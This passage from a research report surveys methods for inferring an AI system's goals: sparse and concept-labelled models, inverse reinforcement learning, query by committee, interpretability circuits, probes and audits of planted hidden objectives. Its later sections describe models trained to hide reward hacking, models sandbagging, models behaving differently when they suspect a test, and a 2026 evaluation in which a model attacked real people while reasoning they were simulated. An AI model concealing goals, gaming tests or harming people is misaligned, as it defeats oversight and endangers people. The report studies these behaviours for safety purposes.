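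Most of what remains in these networks is also unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested non-zero weights one at a time by setting each to zero, recording where the model's predictions changed, and having another language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to work on new text.

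| Model | Weights with a reliable short description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed in the sparse models. That is a large improvement on ordinary networks, but most of the important weights still lack a reliable description. The weights that failed might have roles that take more than one short rule to describe.

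### Networks with few active neurons

An approach that takes less computation is to give a network many neurons but let only a few be active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block could be active for any token. To measure how interpretable the neurons were, they had a language model describe what activates each of 100 neurons, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples.

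The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. An ordinary model with the same number of neurons reached only 66.7%, so most of the improvement came from limiting how many neurons could be active.

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary one to reach the same loss. The researchers trained 35 models of different widths and found that a moderate increase in width can make up for a large reduction in the number of active neurons. By their formula, cutting that number from 64 to eight requires a network about 2.3 times as wide. They suggest that larger interpretable models could be built this way, but their model has only five layers and writes simple stories.

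### A large model with labelled concepts

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, tested a much larger model. Their Steerling-8B has about eight billion weights. Just before the output, a layer represents the text as a mixture of concepts, such as "state elections" or a formal tone. More than 33,000 of these concepts have plain-language labels. The score for each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder.

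In smaller experiments, the researchers found that models performed slightly worse with the concept layer, but the difference did not grow with scale. Before it was trained to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six older open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models used two to 16 times as much computing, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the concept layer.

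The contributions are exact, but they explain only the last step. An ordinary, unreadable network still decides which concepts to activate. Unlabelled concepts also account for part of each prediction. Labels can be incomplete too, and Madsen and colleagues describe how a concept labelled "sports" might also carry hidden information about gender. They say they do not claim the entire model is understandable. If such a model had an internal objective, that objective could be in the part that chooses the concepts, and a user would see only the topics of the words the model produced.

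### Replacing a system and explaining it

An interpretable model of equal accuracy can replace a trained system, but finding one does not reveal the system's goal. Suppose a company has trained a neural network to sort the toy objects, and an analyst finds that the rule "take red things" is just as accurate. If the company replaces the network with the rule, it knows what its machine will do with a red cube. But it can't use the rule to predict what the network would do with that cube, because the network may have learned to take round things.

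In the loan example, the seven-leaf tree and the neural network it would replace are each wrong about 28% of the time, so they could give different answers for up to 56% of applicants. Someone who read the tree to learn why the network had refused a loan could easily get the wrong reason.

Replacing a model with an interpretable one lets the developer choose between goals that more training data of the same kind cannot distinguish. If the analyst lists all the simple rules that fit, "take red things" and "take round things" will both be on the list, and the developer can pick the one that was intended. The developer's knowledge of the intended goal distinguishes the two rules, as a red cube in the training data would have. Rudin and colleagues find that users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model they get, because they can see its flaws, and recommend letting users browse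 the whole Rashomon set of simple models.

To explain the original network, a simple model has to match the network's outputs instead of the real outcomes. Rudin and colleagues accept that this generally involves a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. The network always gives the same output for the same input, so there is no noise to make many different models equally accurate. A large Rashomon set doesn't help either, since most of its members are other models that happen to predict the real outcomes as well as the network does.

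A simple model that matches the network on every training input may still be the wrong explanation. If the red things in training were exactly the round things, "take red things" would match a network that takes round things. To establish what the network will do in a new situation, an explanation has to match how the network works or how it behaves on new inputs.

Madsen and colleagues object that even a perfect explanation of a trained network describes only one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, because another training run could have produced a network that works differently. This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to learn about the world from the model, but much less so for a developer who is about to release that particular network and needs to know what it will do.

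In 2022 a group of alignment researchers proposed making a trained network readable by moving it along a path of low loss until some neuron no longer affected the output, removing that neuron, and repeating. Readers of the proposal objected that such paths do not always exist and that a smaller network is not necessarily readable. The readable network might also have a different goal from the original, because the rule can change along a path of constant loss, as the toy machine showed.

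To explain a network with a readable one, researchers need a way to connect the two. Gao and colleagues tried to do this by training a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, using simple maps called bridges to translate each layer's activity from one network to the other. The training penalised the sparse network if swapping its activity into the ordinary one changed the predictions.

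They then tested the connection by changing a signal in the sparse network for the type of quotation mark from double to single. When they translated this change into the ordinary network, that network became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test with a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

This is better evidence about the original network than equal accuracy would be, because changing one network had the predicted effect on the other. But the networks had only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary. They suggest that developers could use fewer resources by building a bridged network for one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or goal-seeking.

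## Further evidence that narrows the candidate goals

A developer who can't interpret a network's internals can still observe how it behaves in new environments. Many reward functions explain optimal behaviour in one environment, but some of them will predict the wrong behaviour in another and can be ruled out.

### A second environment

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, with square y one step ahead of it and square x just beyond. It walks through y to x and stays there. The robot may get 1 point for each step it spends on x and nothing elsewhere, or it may also get 0.5 points for each step on y. Either way, it does best by going on to x.

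Now suppose the robot starts between the two squares, with y one step to its left and x ten steps to its right. With a discount factor of 0.9, settling at x is worth 10 × 0.9^9, or about 3.9, because the robot has to wait for its points. Settling at y is worth 5 if y gives 0.5 points per step, and nothing if y gives no points. The robot will therefore go left if it also values y, and right if it values only x.

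The observer can measure how much y is worth relative to x by moving x. If the robot goes right when x is seven steps away but left when x is eight steps away, y must be worth between 48% and 53% as much as x.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a maze with the same ambiguity. They distinguish what more environments can settle from what they never can. Adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change what an optimal agent does anywhere. Nor can any number of environments rule out a constant reward. Experiments can settle everything else, provided that rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches. (This condition excludes potential shaping, since a shaped reward also depends on the state the agent leaves.)

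In their proof, the experimenter has complete control over where actions lead. The experimenter pairs up the states and has the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. A knockout tournament of these choices identifies the best state, and a similar one identifies the worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there permanently and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best state, the remaining state's reward is 30% of the way from the lowest reward to the highest.

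The experimenter finds the point of indifference for all the states at once by repeated halving. With 1,024 states, ten environments are enough to find the best state and ten to find the worst. Seven more determine every other reward to within 1% of the full range.

Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also study a greedy method for choosing from a limited set of environments. At each step, it picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of the remaining reward functions. They prove that this method needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible method.

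The test used 10-by-10 grids in which the experimenter could only build walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 each, and the rest were worth nothing. When the observer saw only one layout, the largest error in a square's estimated value averaged more than five points, even with the best combination of layout and settings.

### When two environments are enough

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that choose slightly at random, much like the Boltzmann-rational agents described earlier. Such an agent's choices show how much better one action is than another. But an action's value combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows, and the choices do not separate the two.

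Cao and colleagues show exactly how much this leaves open. The observer can assign any long-run value v(s) to each state s, and the reward function

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

will produce the observed policy π. Here λ measures how random the agent is, and the sum runs over all possible next states. With 100 states and four actions there are 400 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each state.

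A second environment gives another 300 numbers about the same 400 rewards. If the two environments differ enough, this determines every reward up to a constant added to all of them. A different discount factor can have the same effect. Suppose an agent takes an action 73% of the time because it is worth 1 point more than the alternative. The agent might get that point immediately, or it might get 1.11 points one step later, which are worth the same at a discount factor of 0.9. If the discount factor falls to 0.5, the agent will still take the action 73% of the time if the reward is immediate, but only 64% of the time if it is delayed.

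Two environments that are nearly the same do not work in practice, because small errors in measuring the policy then become large errors in the inferred rewards. There may also be no reward function that fits the behaviour in both environments, which would mean that either the agent does not pursue one fixed reward function or the observer has the wrong model of how it decides.

Both results hold only if the agent pursues the same rewards everywhere and understands each new environment. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) think the assumptions behind Amin and Singh's result are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. A similar doubt applies to the agents trained in mazes, since some of them reached the cheese in many positions but not in others.

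Changing the environment can still separate systems with equal scores when nobody can calculate a reward function. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe walking robots for which a simple oscillator that ignores sensor input performs about as well as learned controllers on standard benchmarks. When the sensors become noisy, the learned controllers get much worse and the oscillator keeps working. But this is a difference in method, since both kinds of controller have the same goal, walking.

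### Asking where good models disagree

To design a useful second environment, an experimenter needs some idea of which goals to separate. A set of trained models can supply one. The procedure, known as query by committee, works as follows:

1. Train several models that fit the training data about equally well.
2. Run them on new inputs that nobody has labelled, and find the input on which their votes are most evenly split.
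3. Ask a person for the right answer.
4. Discard the models that got it wrong, train replacements on the enlarged data, and repeat.

The greedy choice of mazes follows the same principle, but with reward functions in place of trained models.

If the committee includes all 16 of the toy machine's perfect rules, each label halves the number of rules left, so four labels leave one. If it includes only the three simple rules that fit, two labels are always enough. Labelling a red cube separates "take red things" from the other two rules, and labelling a green ball separates those two from each other.

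The committee saves the most work when informative inputs are rare. If one unlabelled object in 1,000 is a red cube or a green ball, someone who labels objects in random order will go through about 1,000 on average to reach one, while the committee would pick it out immediately.

This fails if all the models in the committee share a bias. Suppose training produces "take red things" 95% of the time. There is then a 77% chance that five runs with different seeds all produce that rule, and if the models agree about every object, the method cannot identify which ones to label. One remedy is to reward the models for disagreeing on unlabelled inputs while they still fit the training data, much as Feng and colleagues did with image classifiers. But the models may then also learn odd rules such as "red on the left, round on the right", which the developer will have to use labels to rule out. No version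 of the method helps if the unlabelled collection contains no red cubes or green balls.

The labels also restrict only what the next model can learn. To find out what an existing robot pursues, the developer has to show that robot the red cube and watch what it does. And whoever writes the labels has to know the right answer, which is easy for a cube but may be hard for an agent's long, technical plan.

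### How many explanations fit one network

Evidence from inside a network might settle questions that behaviour leaves open, but more than one explanation may fit that evidence too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to list the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed the "exclusive or" function, which for the toy objects means choosing those that are red or round but not both.

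A network could compute "red or round, but not both" in several ways. It could check that an object is red or round, then check that it isn't both. Or it could look separately for "red but not round" and "round but not red" and accept either. An explanation has to state which steps the network takes and which neurons carry them out.

Some interpretability researchers first look for a circuit, then label its neurons with logical steps. Méloux and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits in the network, with an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels for each, or 45,543 explanations in all.

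Other researchers begin with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its steps. To test a match, they change the value of a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change to the neurons, and check that the two give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the network and found 159 matches that passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation. No network had exactly one explanation based on a circuit.

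Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. This is mildly encouraging for large models, which must fit many tasks into one network. However, in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and control the network, even if other explanations would work equally well. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations rest on different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough for those who want a single one. They suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation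 to account for the whole network and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out, or checking each explanation against several criteria. The survey by Barez and colleagues takes a step toward such standards by proposing a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating these explanations.

For questions about goals, the pragmatic reply is reasonable when the rival explanations predict the same behaviour. The "exclusive or" network has only four basic inputs, and all 45,543 explanations predict the same output for each of them. The choice matters when explanations predict different behaviour on new inputs. If a robot was trained where red things are always round, an analyst could label the same neurons "red thing in the bin" or "round thing in the bin", and both labels would pass every test using objects from training. To choose between them, the analyst would have to show the robot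 a red cube and record what those neurons do.

### Beliefs and plans inside a language-model agent

An agent with a mistaken map can look aimless even when it is heading steadily for where it believes its goal is. Arghal and colleagues therefore combined behavioural tests with measurements of internal activity. They studied gpt-oss-20b, the small language model whose beliefs and actions Okcu and colleagues had compared. The model tried to reach a goal square on grids written as text.

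The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. But its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or mirrored a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. A model that followed a fixed habit such as "go right", which would explain what the CoinRun agents did, would have failed this test.

A useless object did affect the model. When the researchers added a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

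They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. One probe reconstructed the grid from activity recorded before the model began to reason. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average were right on the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been errors about where things were.

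This evidence is weaker than it sounds because two of the four moves are often equally good in an open room, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to using a single best guess for each location. When they allowed several candidate locations, more moves fitted the reconstructed grids than the real one, but any move is more likely to fit when there are more candidates.

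Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time from activity after reasoning, and 42% from activity before it. Accuracy was lower for longer plans. The best result for predicting all of the first five moves was 7.3%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for a causal link, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Replacing it in every layer where the model reads the grid is much like giving the model a different grid, so that result reveals little about how the model represents its goal. Arghal and colleagues describe the causal link as an open problem, and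 without one, the map and the plan do not meet this report's definition of an internal objective.

The researchers had also told the model its goal. Their methods show how a model represents a task someone has given it, which is easier to study than a goal acquired in training. The attraction to the useless key looks more like something left over from training, and the evidence for it was only behavioural.

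### Audits of planted behaviour

An auditor who does not know what a model might be hiding can't decide in advance what to probe for. To study this problem, researchers plant a hidden objective in a model and ask other people to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues planted the objective of reward hacking and trained the model to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. It also reports that in a separate 2025 study, teams without access to a model's internals could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

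A human team can't repeat such an audit once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore tested an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each version, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or trying to make users emotionally attached. They also trained the models not to confess.

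The investigator could always chat with the model and had one additional tool in most runs. After each investigation, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The table shows some of the results, averaged over all the models.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
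| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answers, with help from another model | 51.6% |
| Reading transcripts of a general automated safety test | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The first three tools listed after "None" in the table were no better than chat when the investigator had to write the prompts itself. Trying to make the models more honest backfired because they often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

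Sometimes the investigator had good evidence and still reached the wrong conclusion. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The transcripts described this directly, but the investigator took it for a tendency to please the user. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of their tools.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. When they planted the behaviour using documents that described it and trained the model less strongly not to confess, the average success rate across tools was 51.3%, and the best tool reached 86.6%. With example conversations and stronger training against confessing, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

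These differences affect how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. The chance falls only to about 8% if the audit would have caught such a goal 22% of the time, but to about 1.5% if it would have caught it 87% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of their training methods best represents future frontier models.

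Planted behaviours may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces inside a model, while an accidental goal could be more spread out. A tool may also recover the training data instead of anything like a goal. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When the investigator had it write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which was enough to reveal the behaviour.

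The success rates also leave out false alarms, since an investigator who guesses wrong nine times and right on the tenth still counts as successful. An auditor of a real model would not know whether there was anything to find. Many of the 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery, could be habits, so finding them does not show that the same tools would find an internal objective.

### Models that suspect a test

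Behavioural evidence is weaker if a model acts differently when it detects a test. Suppose a robot is meant to collect red things but collects round ones unless it detects a test. If it detects each test with 90% probability, independently of the others, it has a 35% chance of passing all of ten tests but almost no chance of passing all of 100. If every test contains the same clue and the robot can detect it, the robot will pass them all, and more tests with that clue will add no evidence about its goal.

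Developers can try to catch such a model by monitoring its actions and written reasoning while it is in use. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

Suspicion can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results for models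 from other companies.

If a model attacks only because it believes that nobody is real, the attack may reflect a mistaken belief rather than a willingness to do harm. But a model could also adopt that belief because it permits an attack the model is already inclined to make, and its written reasoning would look much the same. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.
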